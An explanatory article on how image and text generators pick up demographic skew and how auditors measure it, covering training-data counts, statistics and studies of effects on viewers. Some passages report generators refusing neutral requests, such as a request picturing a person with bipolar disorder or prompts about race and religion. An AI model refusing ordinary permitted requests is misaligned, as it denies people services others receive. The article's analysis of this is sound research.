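# Auditing creative AI tools for discriminatory patterns in training data and generated output

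## How image and text generators are built and audited

An image generator is a program that turns a written request into a new picture. A text generator turns a request into new writing, such as a bedtime story. Developers make both by machine learning, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its output resembles a huge collection of examples, most of them from the web. These collections show some groups of people often and others rarely, and some mainly in demeaning or stereotyped roles. Developers and outside researchers audit generators because the output can repeat or exaggerate these patterns.

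An audit here means examining a dataset or a generator's output by a stated procedure that others could repeat. The auditor looks for discriminatory patterns, which are regularities across many items that leave out, demean or stereotype a social group, or serve it less well than other groups.

The request is usually called a *prompt*. A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", names no gender, race, age or other group. This example makes a good test case because the image has to show a person with a particular appearance, which the prompt doesn't specify.

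### From training data to finished picture

Long before anyone types that prompt, the developer collects pictures with captions, which tie the word "doctor" to certain pictures. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) document this stage for an open image generator in *MOSS-Image Technical Report*. They pooled about 5 billion images from public collections, including a version of LAION, a public dataset of captioned web images. They then removed duplicates and pictures that a detector marked as AI-made, which left about 3 billion. A group can already be underrepresented among the doctors in the collection at this point.

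Captions can further skew what a generator learns. Another AI model wrote new captions for the MOSS-Image pictures, and when a picture had both an original and a machine-written caption, training used the machine-written one 80% of the time. If such a model wrote "a female doctor" under pictures of women but only "a doctor" under pictures of men, the generator would learn to associate "doctor" alone with men. The caption checks that Xu and colleagues describe concern the format of the file, so they would not catch this.

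The next step is filtering, in which rules or classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) remove items from a dataset before training. For *Mage-Flow* (2026), another image generator, filtering and removing duplicates cut roughly 10 billion captioned images to 1.3 billion. Xu and colleagues chose to add no further filter. A filter meant to catch poor quality can remove more of one group than of another. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of one automatic quality filter, 25% of the pictures that a program had labelled female passed, compared with 28% of those labelled male.

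Many products change a user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, explains that the chat model revises the prompt automatically. In the guide's example, the revised version of a request for a cat hugging an otter makes both animals "cute and friendly" and gives the scene a "warm, heartwarming style", though the request mentioned neither. Those additions are harmless, but the same step can add an age, a gender or a skin colour to a request for "a photo of a doctor". The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can also use web searches to expand a basic prompt before the image is produced.

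A text encoder then converts the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or image so that similar items lie close together. "Doctor" will lie near "hospital", but it may also lie nearer to "man" than to "woman". *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), identifies this as the first place where skew enters once a request is under way. Many newer systems use a language model as the encoder and give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) removed those instructions and found weaker gender associations in the embeddings of neutral job prompts. They also turned the encoder's intermediate output back into words. The resulting texts contained gendered terms that no user had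 written, and they agreed with the finished pictures on demographic attributes 64% of the time. A general lean towards men in both the texts and the pictures would produce much of that agreement by itself, so the removal experiment is the better evidence.

The generator itself starts from random noise, like television static, and removes it step by step until a clean picture remains. The embedding guides each step. In training, the developer adds noise to real pictures, and the network learns to predict the difference between the noisy and clean versions. According to Smith and colleagues, the network tends to settle on the most probable look for a word like "doctor" and to produce it more often than the training data would warrant. A skew that is larger in the output than in the data is called amplification. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that the compression most generators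 use to save computing power discards fine details that were rare in training, such as particular skin tones.

Many developers add a reward model, a program that scores pictures for quality or for how much people are likely to like them, and use the scores to tune the generator or pick the best of several candidates. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that produced, say, an Asian female doctor from "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise the score while keeping the prompt the same. Under a reward model called HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that began with a non-White label ended with a White one, compared with 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP. These are large shifts from a component meant to judge quality. However, CLIP also supplied the labels, which makes the figures less certain, and picking the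 best of four finished pictures might have much less effect than adjusting the noise.

The final stage is a set of checks on requests and images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one layer that can refuse a request before generation and another that inspects the finished picture and can block it. These checks, too, can keep a group out of the output. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,831 neutral prompts to Google's Nano Banana 2, three times each, and got no image for 21.2% of the requests. Most of those requests were about race, religion and profession. The researchers had built the prompts around known stereotypes, so everyday requests probably fail less often.

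A language model writes a story in a simpler loop. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the model first refers to the doctor as "he", the rest of the story will usually do so too.

### Why one picture proves little

Image and text generators both involve chance. In an image generator, most of it comes from the starting noise, which the software derives from a number called the seed, so the same prompt for a doctor produces a different doctor when the seed changes. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that when seeds were swapped partway through generation, the initial noise largely controlled what appeared, and noise added at later steps made no visible difference.

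Auditors need to study the distribution of a generator's output, meaning the share that falls into each category, such as 70% men and 30% women. One picture from a generator with that distribution will show a man 70% of the time, so it reveals almost nothing about the overall shares. Even a set of ten pictures will show only men about 3% of the time (0.7^10). Screenshots of a single bad result circulate widely and can be a fair reason to start an audit, but they cannot replace one.

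Generating a scene several times helps distinguish a consistent stereotype from a chance result. Dai and colleagues picked out scenes in which Qwen-Image, an open image generator, leaned towards a stereotype over three seeds. They then used new seeds to generate more pictures for 300 of these scenes and 300 rejected ones. Of the selected scenes, 61.2% leaned the same way again, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones. Three pictures are therefore informative, though they can still mislead for any single scene.

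### Where an auditor can look

An auditor can look for discriminatory patterns in a generator's training data, its internals and its output. The internals are the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and the embeddings it computes as it runs. Papers define the labels for an auditor's level of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and studying outputs, and white-box access as adding the weights and other internals. It puts training data under a separate "outside-the-box" heading, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as white-box. It is therefore safer to check which of the three the auditor had access to than to rely on the label.

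A generator's developer has access to its training data, weights, system prompts, logs and output. A company that builds on somebody else's generator may see logs and system prompts, while outside researchers and regulators usually see only output. The main exceptions are open models, whose weights anyone can download, and public datasets such as LAION. Even public sources may not exactly match the data used in training. Xu and colleagues list their public sources, but they removed AI-made pictures with an in-house detector, so an outsider could not rebuild their exact set of 3 billion images from the list.

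OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes training two copies of a model with the same settings, one on the original data and one on data from which filters had removed violent and sexual images. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which suggested a cause. No outsider could have run this comparison, because it requires full access to both versions of the data and the means to train a model on each.

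Developers decide what to publish about their own systems. The ChatGPT Images 2.5 card describes the training data only in general terms. Its test results cover content such as sexual images, hate and violence, but it gives no figures on which groups of people appear when a prompt doesn't specify one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, because it yields evidence about the actual system, and that AI suits this kind of audit well. An auditor can send a generator the same request thousands of times, which nobody can do with a firm's hiring managers. The paper overstates the case when it calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. This holds only if the auditor uses the same route as ordinary users. A direct call to the generator may skip the prompt rewriting in the chat product,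 and a company can update the product the week after the audit. Auditors also can't tell from output alone which stage caused a skew, although OpenAI lets programmers read the revised prompt, which separates at least that step from the others.

### The steps of an output audit

Most published audits examine output, and they follow roughly the same order.

1. **Choose the prompts.** Jobs are the common choice, often in a fixed template such as "a photo of a [job]". Templates are clean but narrow. Dai and colleagues compared 300 templates with fuller scenes about the same subjects. A language model found no hint of either group in 98% of the templates, but in only 37% of the original scenes, all of which were supposed to be neutral. The direction of the skew also changed between template and scene, so a result for "a photo of a doctor" may not hold for a doctor in a village clinic.

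2. **Sample.** The auditor runs each prompt many times and keeps a count of refusals. For a group whose true share is 50%, chance alone moves the observed share by up to about 31 percentage points either way with ten pictures (at the usual 95% level), 10 points with a hundred and 1 point with ten thousand. Practice covers that whole range. Park and colleagues made ten pictures per prompt, though over 1,024 prompts, so their averages are much firmer than any single line. The audit in *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) used 20, and AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, made 10,000 for each profession. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, generated 100 per prompt from each of three open models but only 15 from Google's Gemini, which makes the Gemini figures the shakiest in the comparison.

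3. **Label.** A person or a program assigns each pictured figure a gender, race or skin tone, without that figure having any account of its own to give. Jaiswal and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 caption every picture and then searched the captions for telling words. Their doctor prompt asked for surgery in a hospital, and one open model scored a mere 0.06 on their bias scale from 0 to 1. They credit the surgical clothing with reducing the bias. A plainer reading is that nobody can tell the gender of a masked surgeon, in which case the low score is weak evidence about whom the generator drew.

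4. **Compare with a standard.** The labels give a distribution. In the notation of Jaiswal and colleagues, for a prompt *p* and a label *a*,

   P̂(a | p) = (number of pictures with label *a*) / N,

   where N is the number of pictures. The auditor sets this beside a standard of comparison, such as equal shares or census figures, and the distance between the two is the skew. If 80 of 100 doctors carry the label "man", the share of men lies 30 points above an equal split. Against a workforce that is 60% male, the same pictures lie 20 points off.

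5. **Report the uncertainty.** Smith and colleagues complain that most studies comparing how well generators serve different groups aim for a gap of zero without carrying uncertainty through, which makes noise hard to tell from unfairness. One remedy is the bootstrap: the auditor redraws the set of prompts at random many times, recomputes the result each time and reports the range that holds 95% of the answers. Dai and colleagues did this with 1,000 redraws, and the range for one of their main measures came out only three points wide. That range covers the luck of the draw and leaves out errors in labelling, which can be far larger. When one AI model labelled their neutral Qwen-Image pictures, 52.5% showed the stereotype. When a second model labelled the same pictures, 37.0% did.

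## What counts as a discriminatory pattern

An audit produces a number, such as 80 men among 100 generated doctors, but that number alone doesn't settle whether the generator treats anyone badly. Smith and colleagues call the measurement "bias" and a target that somebody has set "fairness", and they complain that most papers never defend the target they use. A discriminatory pattern lies between bias and fairness, because it requires both a regularity that an auditor can count and a judgement that the regularity treats a group badly.

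### The kinds of pattern

The absence of a group is the easiest discriminatory pattern to count. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of firefighters with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open image generator, and their labelling program classified 0.0% of them as showing women. The pattern is visible only across the whole set, since any single picture could be a good picture of a firefighter.

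Stereotyping concerns how a group appears. SDXL generated mostly women for the word "beautiful" and mostly men for "intelligent", so a developer could equalize the overall numbers of men and women without fixing the stereotypes of either. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI*, a paper on pictures of video-game players, separates representational bias (who is included) from presentation bias (how they look).

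Some stereotypes are flattering, but demeaning content ties a group to something that people fear or despise. When AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of a terrorist, the most common label was Middle Eastern, and none was labeled White.

A generator can also draw some groups badly. Smith and colleagues cite an audit in which pictures combined White torsos with Black limbs. Other cases are harder to judge. The labelling program that AlDahoul and colleagues built recognised most races more easily in SDXL's pictures than in real photographs, but it did worse on the pictures of Latinx people. SDXL may draw them poorly, but the program also did poorly on real photographs of Latinx people, so part of the problem may lie in the program.

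The last kind of discriminatory pattern is unequal refusal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder and got a content policy notice. One refusal isn't a pattern, so an auditor would have to show that the same request went through more often when it named a different condition, or none.

### Six types that overlap

A survey by Smith and colleagues sorts the field's findings into six types of bias: representation, stereotyping, amplification, composition, censorship and fidelity. Representation covers absence, censorship covers unequal refusal, and fidelity covers images that are more often wrong or badly drawn for some groups. Demeaning content has no type of its own, although the survey's example of stereotyping, a generator that drew dark-skinned people when asked for "a person stealing", is also demeaning.

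Amplification means that the output is more skewed than the training data. For example, women made up 25% of the engineers in one generator's training data but about 10% of the people it drew for "engineer". Composition concerns scenes with several people or objects. For example, a generator asked for a boy feeding a woman drew a woman feeding a boy.

The types overlap a good deal. The feeding picture belongs to three of them: the roles are swapped (composition), the picture contradicts the prompt (fidelity), and the swapped roles are the ones people expect (stereotyping). Censorship can cause absence, because a group whose name triggers refusals will appear in fewer pictures. An auditor who adds up findings by type will therefore count some two or three times.

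Amplification describes where a skew came from, so it isn't really a separate harm. If 10% of the generated engineers are women, women are equally scarce in the output whether their share of the training data was 10% or 25%. Smith and colleagues define amplification as any shift away from the proportions in the training data, so a generator that raised the share of women from 25% to 40% would also qualify. The term is more useful when it covers only output that is more skewed than the training data.

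Auditors who check for all six types can still miss one kind of discrimination because of the labels they use. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, distinguish sexism against women and femininity from sexism against transgender and nonbinary people. Counts of apparent men and women can measure the first kind but not the second, because they put everyone in one of two categories. The program that AlDahoul and colleagues used had only the labels "male" and "female", so its results could not include nonbinary people, whatever images SDXL generated.

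### How a group is seen, and what its members are denied

Amazon once built a program to assess job applicants, and it marked down CVs that contained phrases associated with women. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found racial disparities in car loans, a case that Dong and Wang recount. In both cases people stood to lose a job or money, which researchers usually call *allocative harm*.

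A picture of a male doctor takes nothing from anyone directly, but it may contribute to *representational harm*. Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, describe this as unfair depiction that affects what people believe about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's experiences and status. Proving it requires different evidence from proving discrimination in lending, where an investigator can compare what similar borrowers paid. Representational harm falls on a whole group through other people's opinions, and nobody can identify the picture that caused it.

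Refusals and poor-quality output don't fit neatly into either category. A charity that asks for an illustration for a leaflet on bipolar disorder and gets a policy notice instead has lost a service that other customers receive. So has a paying user who can't get a recognisable picture of their own family. We can see the problem in both cases without a theory of how images affect viewers' beliefs.

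### Where the definition is hard to apply

A single stereotyped picture is not a pattern, though it may still do harm. An insulting picture on a poster can hurt the people it depicts, and a developer may have good reason to block it. A pattern is easier to miss when each picture is unobjectionable on its own. If a thousand users each request one picture of a firefighter and each receives a man, no user has cause for complaint, but the thousand pictures together form a pattern that only someone who collects them can see.

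Generated pictures of an unequal profession often can't be defended as accurate, because they exaggerate the inequality. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold only 44.3% of those jobs.

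Suppose women hold 90% of the jobs in some profession and appear in 90% of the generated pictures of it. Whether to call that discriminatory depends on whether output should mirror society, which we can't determine by measurement. When Sim and colleagues asked people what they would prefer, most wanted generators either to match the real distribution or to show a more even one, and fewer than 5% wanted pictures that reversed the stereotype.

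Output with matching shares can still contain other discriminatory patterns. The men who make up 10% of the people shown might all look incompetent, or the women might all be young. A generator that draws a woman every time picks the more likely gender for each picture, but the set as a whole is wrong because it includes no men.

For an audit, a stereotype is something the generator adds without being asked. Smith and colleagues' definition also requires that the link between group and trait appear "when not prompted". A user who requests a bearded man in traditional Middle Eastern dress and gets one has received what they asked for. But a request for a terrorist names a role and no race, so the generator has added whatever race appears in the picture.

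This rule has a gap. People who see the picture later don't know what the prompt was, so a stereotype the user requested can affect them as much as one the generator supplied. An audit of the generator will miss the requested stereotype, and probably should, since the user chose it. But if a generator drew insulting pictures of one group on request and refused to do so for others, that would be a discriminatory pattern, even though users had asked for every picture.

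### The argument that the pictures do harm

Part of the case against these patterns needs no evidence about viewers' beliefs. In the user studies that Smith and colleagues review, participants called stereotyped pictures disparaging, and being insulted is a harm in itself. The larger claim, that generated pictures worsen the way people treat each other, takes three premises:

1. People see many generated images.
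2. Seeing such images repeatedly shifts what people believe about groups.
3. Those shifted beliefs change how people treat members of the groups.

The first premise is the least controversial. Glickman and Sharot cite estimates of 15 billion AI-generated images online and 10 million Stable Diffusion users. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier and must be higher by now. But the image estimate covers pictures of every kind, and the argument depends on how often an ordinary person sees an AI-generated image of a doctor or manager.

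The effect of generated pictures also depends on what the viewer would have seen instead. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories in August 2020, before image generators were widespread. Across the 685 occupations they could match to US workforce figures, the faces were on average 57.5% male, against 54% in the workforce. News text about the same occupations leaned toward neither gender. Ordinary online pictures were thus already skewed, so generated ones make matters worse only if they are more skewed than those they replace. This looks likely for some jobs, since about 95% of SDXL's doctors were labeled "male".

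Somebody also has to choose an image before others see it. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, studied this choice in five experiments with 2,994 US adults. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plan before collecting data so that they couldn't later pick the analysis that best suited their theory. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the AI images on offer were stereotyped. Being aware of the problem did not stop them from choosing harmless stereotypes. So the mix of images a generator offers seems to affect what gets published, even when a person makes the selection.

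### Do the pictures change beliefs?

The second premise has the most direct evidence, and the results are mixed.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered studies on separate topics: race in certain professions, gender in professions, the appearance of Middle Eastern men, and the appearance of Middle Eastern women. Participants looked at six generated faces, described them and then answered a question about the group. In the study of Middle Eastern women, some participants saw six women with covered heads, generated by the ordinary SDXL. Others saw pictures from a modified version, in which half of the women had their hair uncovered. Participants then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern women wear a head covering. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

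Compared with these baseline groups, people who saw the more varied pictures gave less biased answers in all four studies. People who saw the ordinary SDXL pictures gave more biased answers in three studies, and the other found no significant effect. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to an AI or an artist made no difference. The paper's text gives the direction and significance of these shifts, but their sizes appear only in a chart.

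A lower estimate of how many women cover their heads shows less bias only if people were guessing too high before. If the true share is well above half, the varied pictures may have made people less accurate. Participants had also just studied six examples, and may naturally have relied on them when asked about percentages.

In an experiment with 100 people, Glickman and Sharot repeatedly showed participants six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and asked them to click on the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants then viewed images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The share of clicks on White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

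The difference between those changes is about 7 percentage points (95% range 1 to 13), or d = 0.46 as a standardised effect. d is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread among individuals, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium. A follow-up experiment found the same thing. The effect is respectable for such short exposures, although the range is wide and the researchers leave open whether the change lasts.

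The experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues used Google results, so it is only indirect evidence about generated pictures. But it was preregistered and had a stronger sample of 423 people from a nationally representative US panel. Each participant searched for 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture or a piece of news text for each. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men.

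On a scale from 0 (no association with either gender) to 1 (complete association), the picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 stronger than those of the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. The gap was much larger for some occupations. For example, the association of "model" with women was 0.32 in the text group and 0.62 in the picture group. Still, the average shift was small, and it was measured immediately after the task in people who had chosen and uploaded the pictures, which takes more attention than scrolling past them.

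Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants an implicit association test, which infers automatic associations from how fast people sort words into categories. The picture group linked men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the control group did, and the difference remained three days later. But the gap between the picture and text groups wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers call their results on this test only "suggestive".

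Sim and colleagues found evidence against the second premise. Across three studies, 1,881 people took part in what looked like a trial of a new image generator. The researchers controlled whether participants saw stereotyped sets of pictures, balanced sets, sets that reversed the stereotype, or only objects such as books and phones. They then tested how much more readily participants associated brilliance with men than with women.

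People who saw stereotyped pictures showed no more of this bias than people who saw only objects. Reversed pictures lowered it, and balanced ones made no significant difference. Sim and colleagues suggest that the bias was already strong and that a brief exposure couldn't add much to it. That is plausible, but it also means that one more stereotyped picture may do little damage to people who have already seen thousands. These results conflict less with the other experiments than they seem to, because sorting words at speed and estimating percentages measure different things.

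Sim and colleagues also found that more frequent users of image generators tended to hold more openly sexist views. The generators may have influenced them, or people with such views may use generators more.

For written output, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 people, using character descriptions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, they stress that a claim of amplification requires a comparison with the bias people had before they encountered the AI. As the title indicates, the effect can be reversal as well as amplification.

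### Do the beliefs change treatment?

Evidence for the third premise is much thinner. The most direct evidence is a 2022 paper by Vlasceanu and Amodio. According to Sim and colleagues' summary, people who saw stereotyped image-search results for an occupation favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped results. This is the right kind of experiment because it tests whether pictures affect a decision about a person. But it used search results, and the hiring decisions were made in a study and didn't affect anyone's career.

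The rest of the evidence is indirect. Sim and colleagues cite research in which implicit bias correlates with biased behaviour, and in which fewer women stay in fields whose members think success requires brilliance. Neither finding shows that a shift of a few points after viewing pictures for an afternoon would change anyone's conduct. Guilbeault and colleagues expect online images to affect people's economic opportunities, but they measured ratings and reaction times. To test the premise properly, researchers would have to show different pictures to people who hire or lend, then compare whom they interview or what terms they offer.

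## Who appears in the training data, and how far the skew reaches the output

When 90% of the engineers a generator depicts are men, the training data is the obvious place to look for the cause. But the data may include hundreds of millions of pictures, and web pictures rarely come with labels for gender or race. Auditors have to count people themselves by searching captions, running programs over the pictures and checking small samples by hand.

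### Counting people in hundreds of millions of pictures

The easiest method is to search the captions for words such as "woman", "Black" or "engineer" and count the matches. This can find people whose identity doesn't show in a photograph. For example, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that searched captions for queer identity terms to see how often they occurred with sexualized content.

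A caption search misses everyone whose caption names no group, and it misses some groups more than others. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that in training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for men. People who write captions seem to mention gender mainly when it is unexpected. Suppose 10 of every 100 mechanics pictured are women. A search for gendered words would find about 7 women and 27 men, and put women's share at 20%, twice the true figure.

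A word can also have several meanings. When Seshadri and colleagues searched for "president", they found the heads of a cricket board, a business association and a basketball team's operations, while the generator's images mostly showed national leaders.

Girrbach and colleagues counted the people pictured in LAION-400M, a version of the LAION dataset with about 400 million captioned images. LAION distributes only the images' web addresses, and by September 2022 nearly a tenth of the images had disappeared, leaving 376 million. A detection program drew a box around every person it found, 277 million in all. The researchers set it to accept doubtful cases because they preferred a few false detections to missing people.

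They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size the programs' gender labels no longer reliably matched those given by humans. This removed 28% of the detected people and left 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures. Many of the people removed were presumably in crowds or backgrounds, so the count will understate any group that mostly appears there.

Girrbach and colleagues had three vision-language models, which are programs that answer questions about pictures, each label a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models agreed on, and used them to train a faster classifier that labelled the rest. Requiring agreement removes random errors but not errors that all three models share. The researchers used a similar procedure for seven race and ethnicity categories, but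 chose the sample by searching captions for related countries and terms. All of these labels record only how a person looks to a program, and some are wrong.

Hand-checking shows how often the programs fail. One person reviewed the boxes in 200 pictures and found 82.5% of the pictures fully correct. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box. With 200 pictures, the 82.5% has a margin of error of about 5 points. A sample that size is large enough to estimate how common a frequent error is, but it would include a group that appears in one picture in 200 only about once. To include small groups when checking the labels, Girrbach and colleagues drew 648 pictures spread over the predicted genders and races.

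### What the counts show

About 42% of the boxes around people in LAION-400M are labeled "male" and 35% "female". Girrbach and colleagues say this imbalance explains why CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, treats men as the default, but a ratio of six to five seems too small to cause that by itself.

The figures for race are more lopsided and less complete. The classifier labelled 28% of the boxes White, about four times as many as Black, the next largest group. It labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear", so White people make up over half of those it assigned a race.

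An auditor can learn little from totals like these about who is shown as an engineer or a nurse. That requires *co-occurrence*, a tally of how often a group appears together with a particular word, trait or setting. For the word "nurse", the auditor takes all pictures whose captions contain it, counts how often each group appears, and compares each group's share with its share of the whole dataset.

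Girrbach and colleagues did this for 63 words related to crime. For each group they calculated

relative change = (share among the crime pictures ÷ share in the whole dataset) − 1.

The share of people labelled Middle Eastern roughly tripled, rising by 206%. The share of Black people rose by 51% and the share of men by 57%, while the shares of White and East Asian people each fell by 22%.

A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a criminal, a victim, a detective or an actor in a thriller, and the tally can't separate these cases. A generator trained on the same captions may still learn to associate the people pictured with crime.

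Co-occurrence can also reveal themes that the auditor didn't think to search for. Girrbach and colleagues had a model write a description of each detected person, grouped the descriptions into topics and scored every pairing of a group *i* with a topic *t*:

PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ].

The score, called pointwise mutual information, is zero when a group and a topic are unrelated and positive when they appear together more often than they would by chance. The highest-scoring topics included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault or injury for Black men, and beauty pageants and pregnancy for White women.

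The regional topics need some caution because the race classifier was trained on pictures whose captions contained words for particular countries and cultures. It may therefore recognise a Middle Eastern man in a headscarf and robe more readily than one in a business suit. If so, part of the link between Middle Eastern people and Islam, another high-scoring topic, comes from the counting method.

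### Defining and measuring amplification

Once an auditor has a count for the data, they can check for amplification, meaning output that is more skewed than the matching training data. Seshadri and colleagues measure it in percentage points. If *T* is the percentage of women in the training pictures for an occupation and *G* is the percentage in the generated ones, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

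The figures for engineers mentioned earlier come from a study of Stable Diffusion. Women made up about 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and about 10% in the output, which is about 25 and 40 points short of an even split. The amplification is the difference between those two gaps, 40 − 25 = 15 points. A negative result would mean that the generator had reduced the skew.

A toy example, which does not describe any real system, shows how a generator could do this. Suppose that generation squares the odds. If 75% of the engineers in the data are men and 25% are women, the odds are 3 to 1. Squared, they become 9 to 1, so the output is 90% men and 10% women. An even split would stay even, because the square of 1 is 1. A 90/10 split would become roughly 99/1. That last change is only about 9 points on the scale above, yet it removes almost nine in ten of the women, so a measure in points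 can make the worst cases look minor.

The definition of amplification requires a count of the training data, but many claims of amplification don't include one. For *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) had nine people label 5,000 pictures from five open generators. Only 3% of the chief executives drawn by the generator FLUX, for instance, were women. The researchers conclude that the models "encode and amplify" society's skew and that most of it comes from the training data. But they didn't count anyone in that data, so the models could be accurately copying a very skewed collection.

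Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *How I Met Your Bias* of studies that compare output with employment statistics. Such a comparison shows how much the pictures differ from the actual workforce, but not whether the developer should fix the data or the generator.

### Why much of the gap disappears

The engineer figures look exactly like the toy example, but Seshadri and colleagues found a different explanation. They split the training captions for "engineer" by whether they stated a gender. Women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions stated a gender and only 10% of the pictures whose captions didn't. An even mix of the two groups gives the overall 25%.

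The test prompt, "a photo of the face of an engineer", states no gender, so the fair comparison is with training images whose captions don't state one either. Women made up 10% of those images and 10% of the output. On this evidence, the generator didn't amplify the skew. The survey by Smith and colleagues nevertheless uses the engineer as its example of amplification and omits the main finding of the paper it cites.

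Seshadri and colleagues extended this to 62 occupations. For each one they took 500 training pictures and generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts. A program labelled the faces. They began with any caption that contained the occupation, then made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways. One was to drop captions with gender words. Another was to choose the captions whose embeddings lay closest to the prompt's, which for "teacher" replaced guitar and yoga teachers with teachers in classrooms. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average amplification fell as follows:

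| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption containing the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the generator's tendency to amplify the skew. Many of those captions state a gender, and the generator followed such instructions 98% of the time, which left little room for amplification. Among captions without gender words, the average amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

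Some amplification also remained with the usual short prompts, and the amount depended on the wording. After both restrictions, amplification was 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" an occupation, more than chance could explain, and 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" an occupation, which could be due to chance. The averages leave out occupations whose skew changed direction between the training data and the output. Seshadri and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, because the encoder's training data isn't public.

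None of this helps the person who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it does change the remedy. If captions mention gender mainly for women, adding more pictures labelled "female engineer" may do little for a prompt that says only "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type. By the same reasoning, removing gender words from all engineer captions should bring the output nearer to 25% women, though the researchers didn't train a model to test this.

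### How well the data predicts the output

Girrbach and colleagues asked more broadly whether the words that go with men in the data also produce men in the output. They took a list of social categories from Guilbeault and colleagues, who ran the Google image experiment, and kept the 2,261 that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each category, they took the training pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. Then they generated pictures with the prompt "A picture of a [category]" until they had 100 that each showed one clearly gendered person, or had made 500 attempts.

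Girrbach and colleagues found that a straight line through their results accounted for 64% of the variation between categories for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. For CLIP, they measured how closely each category's embedding matched pictures of women and men, and the line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on the pictures. They summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from co-occurrence.

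The 60–70% figure is an R², which measures how well one set of numbers predicts another. It does not measure amplification, so it does not show that 60–70% of the bias comes from the data and the model adds the rest. If a generator multiplied every category's distance from 50% by 1.5, the data would predict its output perfectly, with an R² of 100%, even though every skewed category would show amplification.

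The unexplained third may not come from the model either. With 100 pictures per category, chance can move a share by up to 10 points. Girrbach and colleagues also point to indirect links, where a word picks up a gender from words that often appear near it. The match itself also calls for some caution. LAION-400M is only a stand-in for the larger LAION collection, parts of which were used to train the Stable Diffusion models. One of the programs that helped to label the training pictures also labelled the generated ones, so its errors could make the two look more alike.

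Even so, a correlation of 0.80 over more than two thousand categories is strong evidence that simple co-occurrence matters a lot. The researchers got no clear result for race because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

### Where extra skew could enter

Seshadri and colleagues studied early versions of Stable Diffusion, so their finding that little skew remained may not hold for newer generators with different text encoders and more tuning. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could add skew beyond what the training images contain. The evidence for these mechanisms comes from different systems, so their effects can't simply be added up.

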